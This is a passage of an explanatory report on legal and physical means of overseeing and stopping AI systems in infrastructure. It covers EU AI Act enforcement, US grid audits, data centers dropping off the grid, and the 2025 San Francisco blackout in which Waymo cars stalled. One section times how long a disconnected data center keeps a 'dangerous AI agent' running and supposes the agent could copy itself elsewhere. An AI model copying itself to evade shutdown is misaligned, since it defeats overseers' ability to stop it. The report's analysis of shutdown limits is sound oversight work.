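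The 2026 amendments give more of this work to the Commission's AI Office, which alone now supervises developers that make both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. If OpenAI sold an insurer a claims agent that used OpenAI's own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and a national authority would supervise the insurer. Critical infrastructure is an exception, and national authorities still do all the supervision there.

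If a national authority needs information about a general-purpose model built into a vendor's product and can't get it from the companies, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. According to the version of the Act on Springlex, the AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data such as logs, which may otherwise be deleted after six months. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can inspect only premises in the EU, so it could fine a California developer with no European office but could not inspect its premises. In some EU countries, it also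 needs a judge's permission to inspect.

The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models directly when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether a model complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through the model's ordinary software interface or by other means, including source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reported that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the Commission assess EU-wide risks.

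### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

A national authority that finds a system dangerous can order the developer or deployer to fix it, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it out of use where it is already running. The company must comply within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority sets a shorter deadline. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country.

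Companies normally get at least 10 working days to respond before an authority decides, but the authority can skip this step in urgent cases, so a same-day order is legally possible. A lack of evidence is the more likely obstacle, since an authority that had never seen the system's documentation would struggle to justify such an order.

The AI Office has a slower procedure for the systems it supervises. Before it formally finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and then allow a reasonable time to comply. If a national authority asks it to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will. It can also order corrections under the faster general powers, which the European Union kept available to it in the 2026 amendments. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself.

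A cloud firm that only hosts a system is neither its developer nor its deployer under the Act. EU product-safety law lets authorities order internet companies to restrict access to an online interface as a last resort against a serious risk. That power might work against a chatbot's website, but it is less suited to a model that exchanges data with a utility's computers.

### Grid security audits in the United States

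The closest American equivalent to the EU's inspections is the audit system for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Six regional organizations audit the companies that own and operate the grid, normally every three years for the most important operators. Auditors can demand evidence that a company has followed the standards, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

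Congress gave NERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, and an AI vendor is usually none of these. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission called for a standard on suppliers in 2016, it said it wasn't imposing duties on the suppliers themselves. The resulting standard took effect in 2020 and requires utilities to have a plan for the risks that vendors bring, such as undisclosed security flaws. It doesn't cover the terms of the contract or whether the vendor keeps to them. An auditor can therefore check that a utility has considered how it would learn of a break-in at its vendor, but can't go to the vendor and look for one.

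NERC's cybersecurity standards also apply only to systems whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. They would usually cover software that sends instructions to power plants every few minutes, but not software that forecasts tomorrow's demand. The standards deal with matters such as who can log in and how a utility would recover from an attack, so an audit can find that a forecasting system is secure without establishing whether its forecasts are accurate.

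Most local distribution lines also fall outside these standards. State utility commissions can examine the books of the private companies that run them, but they have little or no authority over many city-owned utilities and cooperatives.

### Crash reports and state disclosure laws

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its current order gives them five days to report the most serious crashes and lets them report minor ones monthly. The agency can then investigate, demand records and push for a recall. Because the order covers only crashes, it didn't require Waymo to report how many of its cars stopped during the San Francisco blackout, and Waymo hasn't disclosed the number.

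No federal law requires similar reports about general-purpose AI models. California and New York have passed laws to fill part of this gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

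New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives officials a general right to test a model or requires independent tests of a developer's kill switch. California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

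These laws would do little to help investigators examine most infrastructure AI. A company that makes forecasting software for utilities is unlikely to train a model near the size threshold. If its product used a large model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the state would learn about that developer's safety framework but not about the forecasting product.

### Access that companies choose to give

Federal access to the largest models before release depends mainly on the developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a wider "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any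 licensing requirement. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or how often companies take part.

Voluntary access can be technically better than access required by law, because a cooperative developer can lend engineers and remove a model's safeguards for testing. But it isn't a right to audit, since the developer can delay or limit it. In 2025, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. The companies most likely to volunteer are large developers with safety teams, and a small vendor of grid software has little reason to do the same.

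Infrastructure owners can protect themselves better by contract. An audit clause lets a customer examine a supplier's records, often once a year and with notice. Large cloud firms rarely let ordinary customers inspect their buildings or servers, and instead provide reports by outside accountants. These reports cover matters such as security and backups but don't test the AI models that customers run on the servers.

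An audit clause also binds only the companies that signed the contract. A utility whose vendor contracts with a cloud firm can inspect that firm only if the vendor has negotiated that right for its customers. Most utilities can't get such terms from Amazon or Microsoft on their own. In the EU, finance is an exception because banks can pool their audits and regulators appoint a lead overseer for each critical technology supplier.

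The 2026 amendments to the AI Act strengthen the obligations between the company responsible for a high-risk system and its suppliers. The company must have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the supplier of any AI model inside the system, that specifies the information and technical access it needs to comply. The EU can now fine either side for failing to do this. However, a utility that only uses the finished system isn't part of the agreement.

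### Trade secrets

Companies often resist disclosure by saying that their records contain trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In the United States, this argument usually fails against a regulator with a clear legal right to the records, but it works much better against journalists, researchers, customers and other agencies.

In 2022, Waymo sued to keep parts of its driverless permit application secret after someone requested it from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo argued that these parts, which covered how it handles emergencies and what its cars would do if they drove where they shouldn't, were trade secrets. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo. The department still had the information, but a San Francisco fire chief planning for a stalled fleet would have had to ask the department or Waymo for it.

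Companies can also limit what the public learns from federal crash reports by asking the vehicle safety agency to withhold the description of a crash as confidential, as Tesla did for its robotaxis in 2025. California's law on AI developers lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Under the AI Act, companies cannot refuse to give a regulator information because it is a trade secret, but the regulator must keep it confidential. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies and name the parties, but it can leave out their secrets. This seems reasonable for source code, but less so for basic facts such as which model a utility depends on. Those facts are also harder for outsiders to learn because countries register high-risk infrastructure AI separately from the EU's main database.

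Security is another reason for secrecy. Since 2020, NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission have withheld records of utilities' cybersecurity violations from the public to avoid helping attackers. As a result, a city can't easily find out whether the utility it relies on failed a cybersecurity audit.

### What infrastructure owners can't see

Audit rights usually rest on the assumption that the infrastructure owner knows what AI it uses. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* by interviewing 32 senior staff at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that the organization hasn't approved.

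All but one of the organizations reported that staff used unapproved AI tools. The exception had blocked these tools early. Some interviewees thought that 80 or 90 percent of staff used them, mostly to draft documents, look up regulations and write code. Staff had pasted engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into public chatbots. One organization's software for detecting sensitive data leaving the network was triggered more than 1,300 times in a month.

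Some of the AI arrived through approved software. Interviewees complained that vendors switched on new AI features with little notice and mentioned them only in small print. One said that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and that customers couldn't tell which model they were using. A deployer that doesn't know about a change can't report it, which matters for the EU's exemption for older systems.

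Staff can get around a block on AI tools by using their own phones, which the employer can't monitor. Several organizations therefore preferred to allow some use so that they could monitor it. Even then, few records showed how AI had influenced a document or decision. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that an organization could formally comply with the rules and still be unable to work out what happened in an incident. Australian law requires infrastructure operators to manage their risks and report cyber incidents, which is difficult without records of how AI was used.

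The study found no serious harm and no unapproved AI agents, and interviewees said the most sensitive systems were well protected. But the interviewees were mostly managers describing their own organizations, so they could report only the use they knew about or suspected. The 27 organizations also weren't representative, even of the three sectors. The evidence shows that owners' records of AI use are incomplete, but not how often the missing records would matter in an emergency.

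### A utility, a vendor and a cloud firm

Suppose a private utility buys electricity demand forecasts from a software vendor whose model runs on a cloud firm's servers. One hot afternoon the forecast is far too low, so the utility has arranged too little power and has to cut off some customers. The cause could be bad weather data, an unannounced change to the model or a fault in the cloud. Investigators would need a different company's records to check each possibility.

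| Record | Who holds it | Who can demand it in the US | Who can demand it in the EU, if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts received and operators' decisions | Utility | State utility commission; federal energy commission | National AI authority; energy regulator |
| Contract and assessment of the vendor | Utility | State commission; NERC's auditors for systems under its standards | National AI authority |
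| Logs of inputs and model versions | Mostly the vendor | Nobody routinely, beyond the utility's copies | National AI authority |
| Training and test data | Vendor | Nobody routinely | National AI authority |
| Source code | Vendor | Nobody routinely | National AI authority, as a last resort |
| Documents on a general-purpose model inside the product | Model's developer | Nobody routinely; state laws require only published or summary information | AI Office, which can pass information to the national authority |
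| Server and access logs | Cloud firm | Nobody routinely | Cybersecurity authority where the cloud firm has its main EU office |
| Staff conversations with unapproved chatbots | Chatbot company, or nobody | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |

American agencies have stronger powers once they open a formal investigation. The federal energy commission can subpoena a vendor's relevant documents. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, can order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of anything, and has used this power on AI companies. Both processes usually take months, so investigators could explain the afternoon's blackout but not in time to prevent a second one the next day. The utility's best chance of a quick answer is to telephone the vendor.

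The EU column may not apply to this example. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, forecasting energy demand isn't high-risk where separate systems handle the core safety functions. The vendor would then have no duty under the high-risk rules to keep logs or documents, so an authority that asked for them might find none.

A model that dispatches electricity by setting how much each power plant produces would be a stronger candidate for the high-risk category. If it sent its instructions without a human checking them, a malfunction could plausibly endanger people, and a regulator could rely on the sentence added in July 2026. NERC's standards would also probably cover a dispatch model for the high-voltage grid, because its errors could take effect within 15 minutes. A utility would have difficulty meeting those standards in a shared cloud, because they were designed for equipment inside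 a security perimeter that the utility controls.

Investigators can subpoena a company's secret records, but only if those records still exist. The vendor may not have recorded which version of the model was running at the time of the incident. The cloud firm may have deleted its logs after a few weeks. If a utility engineer checked a forecast with a chatbot on a personal phone and decided it looked fine, investigators would probably not know to ask about it.

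## Records of data centers leaving the grid, 2024 to 2026

If officials knew which building a dangerous AI system was running in, cutting the building's power would seem the simplest way to stop it, but no government is known to have tried this. Data centers in Virginia and cryptocurrency mines in Texas have dropped off the grid many times since 2022 because of faults on the grid. None of these disconnections was an attempt to stop an AI system, but they show how quickly a site can leave the grid and what its computers do afterwards.

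### How a data center switches to backup power

The usual trigger is a short circuit on a high-voltage line, called a fault. Automatic switches isolate the line within a few hundredths of a second, but until then the voltage drops sharply in the surrounding area. Most customers see a flicker at worst. Servers and their cooling equipment are more sensitive, so data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that detects the drop and immediately switches the servers to batteries.

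How a data center returns to the grid after a voltage drop depends on its equipment, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). A typical battery system returns the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, and if it doesn't, the batteries last long enough to start a diesel generator. Other systems use a flywheel instead of batteries and start a diesel engine right away, and staff usually have to switch the site back by hand. Some data centers also count voltage drops, and three within a minute typically put the whole site on backup power until someone reconnects it.

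The computers keep running during the switch. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the switch is "a clean success" inside the building.

The switch is harder on the grid. Power plants must always produce as much electricity as customers are using. When a very large customer suddenly leaves, the plants briefly produce too much, which speeds up their generators and pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or make power plants disconnect, which could cause a blackout. Grid operators therefore have to quickly reduce the plants' output.

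### Virginia in 2024 and 2025

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects power lines from surges, failed on a line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to restore it, but the fault was still there each time. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

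About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, all of it from data centers. About 1,260 megawatts of this left at the third voltage drop, when the counters reached their limit, and did not return for hours. NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the demand. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes, but operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage down.

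*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (alchristie, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that put the number of data centers in the first event at about 70, though other accounts give 60. The report also described a second event, in February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned and roughly 40 Virginia data centers left the grid at once. PJM, the area's grid operator, serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., and estimates that this loss was also about 1,500 megawatts. Neither event was an emergency, but PJM's senior vice president Mike Bryson worried about the same thing happening with "3,000 megawatts or 5,000 megawatts".

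These data centers left the grid together without anyone deciding that they should. Savalia explains that the industry copied its designs from campus to campus, so the sites had similar equipment with similar settings, which the owners had chosen to protect their own servers.

### Texas

Most of the sites that dropped off the grid in Texas were not AI data centers. A failed transformer in December 2022 caused nearly 400 crypto mines, data centers and oil and gas sites to disconnect, which left the grid with a surplus of nearly 1,700 megawatts, the Miami Herald reported. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then searched its records for sudden losses of more than 100 megawatts and found 24 between November 2023 and May 2025, all at crypto mines (ERCOT, 2025). Eight involved the same four sites in central Texas.

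Crypto mines usually have no backup generators, because they lose little in a power cut except the income from that time. A long power cut would therefore stop most of them, but not a typical commercial data center, whose customers pay for it to stay online.

ERCOT is preparing for larger losses. Its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of large electricity customers that could each cause a sudden loss of more than 3,200 megawatts, the limit ERCOT has set to keep the grid stable. None of the four groups yet operated above that limit, but the assessment estimated that each of the two in northern Texas could eventually drop almost 6,000 megawatts. Since August 2026, Texas has had rules on how well large customers must "ride through" a voltage drop, or stay connected until it passes.

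The same limit would matter to a government that wanted to cut off several AI sites at once. Disconnecting them all in the same second could endanger the grid for everyone else. With some warning, the grid operator could disconnect them in stages while power plants reduced their output.

### Virginia in July 2026

The loss Bryson worried about happened at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused data centers using another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid as well.

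Demand across the region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, according to PJM. Early reports put the loss at about 3 percent, but by these figures it was 3.8 percent. Reuters reported voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, according to *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, Spotlight PA, 2026). PJM reduced power plant output and brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC allows. The event was the largest of its kind that PJM had seen, but it caused no significant reliability problems.

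PJM's engineers thought the data centers should have stayed connected, because the grid's protective equipment handled the fault normally. But NERC's mandatory standards don't apply to data centers. Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to write standards for them and submit the first set by December 31, 2026. That set won't specify how large a voltage drop data centers must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

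Until then, a data center's owner largely decides when the center leaves the grid, and often when it returns. The grid operator learns that the center has left when its demand disappears.

### Emergency orders to use backup power

In 2026 the Energy Department began letting grid operators send data centers onto backup power during electricity shortages. It used section 202(c), the same emergency law it had used to keep the Michigan coal plant open. The department issued 21 orders under this law between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the following two years, by National Law Review's count.

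The first order to PJM on backup power came during a winter storm and ran from January 26 to 31, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM received similar permission in May, June, July, September and October. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for an area from Montana to Louisiana, received it in the summer.

The department can approve these orders very quickly. It approved PJM's January request on the day PJM made it, and did the same in September. The May and July requests took one day, and the June request took three. In each case, the grid operator had asked for the order and could point to an obvious shortage, which would probably not be true of an order aimed at dangerous software.

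The orders let PJM tell data centers and other large customers to start their backup generators as a last resort before or during an "Energy Emergency Alert 3", the stage at which utilities cut off ordinary customers. PJM can pass the instruction through local utilities. Its September request covered batteries as well as generators, including equipment that doesn't feed the grid.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026) directs both PJM and the backup generators to comply. This suggests that the department thinks section 202(c) applies to data centers that have their own generators. If courts agreed, officials could send orders directly to those data centers, but only in an electricity emergency.

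PJM came close to using this power in early July 2026, when demand set a record. It warned data centers and other large customers to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, but didn't need them to switch. As of late July, neither PJM nor the Southwest Power Pool had used this power, Hoplamazian reported. Backup generators did run in Florida in February 2026, when the department issued three emergency orders during unusually cold weather, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

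Some data centers run their generators without an emergency instruction. EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes smoke from diesel generators at a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, Virginia, over the July 4 weekend. PJM said "demand response", which pays customers to use less power from the grid, had kept consumption manageable.

A data center that obeys one of these orders keeps computing, but the July warning shows that a grid operator can contact its largest customers and ask them to act within minutes. Officials who had the authority to shut down an AI system could use the same contacts.

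### The dispute between PJM and FERC

The orders last only days, but PJM expects shortages for years. Its July 2026 capacity auction, which buys commitments from power plants for future years, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM thinks it needs, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM therefore wanted a permanent right to reduce the supply to data centers before other customers. This led to a dispute with FERC, which must approve PJM's rules, over who may choose which customers lose power.

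In March 2026 FERC rejected a complaint in which PJM's independent market monitor asked it to rule that PJM could refuse service to large loads it couldn't supply reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reported that the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break any law or rule without that authority.

On June 18 FERC ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for connecting large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. ERCOT isn't among the six, because the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's authority. FERC said the topics included who pays for new lines, how to treat data centers built next to power plants, and new services for customers who can reduce their power use. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large loads while keeping the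 grid reliable and affordable. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders didn't themselves change any grid operator's rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders also did less than the Trump administration wanted.

PJM's board announced its own plan in July and filed it with FERC in August. New customers using at least 50 megawatts at one site could connect without arranging new power plants to supply them. In return, when a shortage was approaching, they would have to reduce their use or switch to backup power before other customers lost any electricity. PJM (2026) called this "an important first step". The plan would have applied from June 2027. Power Magazine reported that PJM would have run the available power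 plants and called on customers who had volunteered to use less before turning to these new customers.

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It found that the plan intruded on states' authority over retail electricity service and appeared to discriminate against large loads, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM can still order utilities to cut demand in an emergency, but it can't require them to cut off data centers first.

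FERC commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do. But he said it was up to state regulators to write those rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. In PJM's territory, that could mean 14 different sets of rules.

FERC refused to let PJM single out data centers even to prevent blackouts, which is PJM's main job. That makes it harder to argue that a grid operator could cut off a data center because of its AI. A state commission looks like a better place to start, since states regulate the utilities that serve most data centers.

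FERC approved a registry of large loads. It will record each site's location, its expected growth in demand and the power supply its owner has arranged, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The registry could help officials find a particular data center, but it won't show whose AI models run there.

In November the grid operators filed proposals in response to the June orders. PJM proposed to study requests from new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, and other operators concentrated on flexible demand and costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

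### From an order to an empty fuel tank

Suppose a state orders a utility to disconnect a 100-megawatt data center that is running a dangerous AI agent. The utility obeys and gives the site 15 minutes' notice, as PJM did in July. The site has batteries and diesel generators, and the cloud firm that owns it wants to keep it running.

The timeline below uses typical figures for large commercial sites. Batteries usually last 5 to 15 minutes. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many large operators store enough for one to three days.

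| Time after the order | What happens | Is the agent still running? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 minutes | The utility warns the site, and staff check the generators | Yes |
| 15 minutes | The utility disconnects the site, and the batteries take over within milliseconds | Yes |
| About 16 minutes | The generators take over from the batteries | Yes |
| 20 to 30 minutes | The batteries would run out if the generators had failed | Yes, if the generators started |
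| About 12 hours | A site with only the Uptime Institute's minimum runs out of fuel | Not at that site, unless more fuel arrives |
| 1 to 3 days | A site with larger tanks runs out of fuel | The same |

The site's owner could run the generators longer by buying more diesel. A 2-megawatt generator burns about 140 gallons an hour at full load, so the whole site would need about 168,000 gallons a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks. Officials could stop the trucks, but they would need legal authority for that too. An order covering both the generators and the grid connection would save a lot of time, and it would have to bind the data center's owner as well as the utility.

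Within even 12 hours, the cloud firm could move a dangerous agent that was still working to another building, or the agent could copy itself elsewhere if it had the necessary access.

Cutting the power at scale would also be difficult. Virginia alone had issued permits for more than 9,000 diesel generators by August 2025, mostly in two counties, according to a local environmental group cited in Potomac Local's *AI's Growing Power Bill* (2025). The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

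Some AI sites would last much longer without the grid than the one in the table, because they generate their own electricity from natural gas and can run as long as the pipeline supplies it. Others would stop almost immediately. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had left out generators and UPS systems for the AI chips at its new Atlanta data center because the local grid was reliable enough.

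## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the private utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) blacked out about a third of San Francisco. The outage turned off traffic lights but did not directly stop Waymo's robotaxis. Hundreds of them kept driving through the affected area, and many stopped in the street. Four city departments, the mayor and two state agencies had some responsibility for what happened next, but only Waymo could stop the whole fleet, and no official ordered it to.

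### The fire and the power cut

At 1:04 p.m. an electric arc started a fire in a cabinet of switches at PG&E's Mission substation. Exponent, the engineering firm PG&E hired to investigate, concluded in *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) that an insulating board had most likely failed, probably because of moisture and dirt. Protective equipment isolated the fault within 60 milliseconds, as designed, and about 14,000 customers lost power for a sustained period.

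Most of the blackout seems to have come from PG&E's later decision to shut down the rest of the substation so that firefighters could enter safely. According to the electrical workers' union, in IBEW 1245's *How Experience and Skill Guided 1245 Members* (2026), a third of the substation was already offline when a PG&E supervisor arrived, and PG&E's staff worked with its control rooms to shut down the other two-thirds. The number of customers without power peaked at about 130,000 two hours after the outage began (PG&E, 2025). PG&E restored power to most of them that night and to the last on December 23.

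PG&E was slow to tell the city about the fire. San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told city supervisors that PG&E didn't contact her department until two hours after the fire started, Local News Matters reported. *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability* (Barnard, 2026) reports that PG&E says it notified the fire department at 2:30 p.m. City records show that the city had already sent firefighters at 2:18. When they arrived, they had to learn the building's layout from paper diagrams.

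PG&E also gave out poor estimates of when the power would return. They came from an AI model that is usually accurate for small outages but failed during the fire, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in SFist's *There's Fresh Friction Between Lurie and PG&E Over Day-of-Blackout Nutcracker Performance* (2026). Waymo's staff later told supervisors that the estimates had been too optimistic. If Waymo was relying on them, PG&E's faulty AI forecast helped keep Waymo's driverless cars on the road.

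The state had the authority to audit the substation and had used it. After fires there in 1996 and 2003, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered PG&E to upgrade the substation. In May 2026 Exponent reported finding four ventilation fans out of order and rainwater pooling in the basement. A heater meant to keep the failed cabinet dry was probably off, because its wiring let it run only when both of the cabinet's circuit breakers were open. PG&E's staff had also reported suspected water damage in November, after removing the previous breaker from the same position. Exponent was still studying the underlying causes when it published these findings.

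### Why the cars stopped

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance staff for confirmation first and wait for an answer. The company adopted this precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. On December 20 the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars held up other traffic.

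Two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff worked in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a US-based team that handled crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

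This staffing is enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send the same request within an hour or so. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Tesla's ride service in the city had human drivers at the wheel, and the company told the CPUC that its rides continued without interruption.

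Waymo (2026) gave the fullest figures in a January 2026 filing to the CPUC. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car manually. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of retrievals at at least 63.

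SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and the 829 cars involved averaged nearly two each. The 1,593 figure also overstates how often a dark signal stopped a car, because it includes stops that Waymo attributes to ordinary congestion and other drivers. The retrievals include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. However, the stop count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, and a car that blocks an intersection for 90 seconds can still cause a traffic jam.

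### The shutdown, hour by hour

Smaller power cuts had begun at about 9:40 that morning, according to CBS News, and Waymo detected traffic signals without power as early as noon. The company told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with these signals in the first few hours. The city's account, which the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments, is less favorable. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first firefighters to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.

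At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. By then, emergency dispatchers were starting to call Waymo's hotline for first responders. At 4 p.m. the company told the Chronicle that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. Mission Local reported that 125,558 PG&E customers in San Francisco, or 30.3 percent, had no power at 5:41 p.m.

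Requests for remote assistance rose sharply at about 5 p.m. At 5:14 the city sent an ambulance to an address near Seventh and Natoma streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and called again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to a fire in Chinatown, near Grant Avenue. It also sent driverless-car companies an electronic message to avoid the area, and repeated it five minutes later. The first crew arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo car blocked another unit heading to the fire. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Messages to avoid an area may do little to clear a car that is already stuck there.

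Mayor Daniel Lurie was in the emergency department's offices at the time. At 5:46 he texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to the Grant Avenue fire. Lurie sent five messages in three hours, giving the locations of stranded cars from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset and asking about the state of the fleet. Mawakana answered the first reports with a thumbs-up. The Chronicle obtained the messages, and its report appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

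Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It told cars to pull over and park, then called them back to its depots in groups. It let passengers already on board finish their trips where possible, so the cars did not all leave the streets at once. Complaints to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

Lurie and Mawakana also spoke by phone that evening. At 8:24 p.m. she texted, "All locations are clear." She added that Waymo's teams had cleared them before 7 p.m. and had said they would tell Lurie. She apologized for the "disconnect". He asked, "So your cars are off the roads completely?" She replied that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base, and that no one could order a ride.

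Two days later, Lurie told reporters that he had called Mawakana and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that Waymo had complied. The messages don't show when he called, so it is unclear whether the call led to the suspension at 5:55 or only sped up the removal of the cars. Waymo's filing attributes the suspension to conditions on the streets and doesn't mention the mayor. By either account, the company suspended service voluntarily. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

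Lurie had also needed to intervene on June 8, 2025. Dispatchers sent several messages asking that driverless cars avoid an area, then called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. Relying on the mayor to contact an executive works only if the mayor is free and the executive answers, and it would be harder with several robotaxi companies in a major earthquake.

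### What each party could and couldn't do

In March 2026 the Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the stalled cars. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood opened it by saying that "the city cannot regulate Waymo or any other autonomous vehicle company", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

| Party | What it could do on December 20 | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Cut off and restore electricity | See or direct the cars |
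| City transport agency | Send traffic controllers and manage buses and trains | Order the fleet to stop, or see where cars had stalled |
| Police | Direct traffic by hand at dark intersections | Give an order to a driver, since there wasn't one |
| Fire department | Move individual cars, usually with Waymo's help | Clear many cars without taking crews away from emergencies |
| Emergency management | Ask cars to avoid an area and call Waymo's hotline | Make Waymo answer quickly |
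| Mayor | Contact Waymo's co-chief executive directly | Suspend Waymo's permits |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspend Waymo's permit for driverless cars | Park the cars itself |
| CPUC | Suspend paid rides and demand data | Move the cars, or stop them from driving empty |
| Waymo | Suspend service and send instructions to every car | Answer its cars' requests fast enough |

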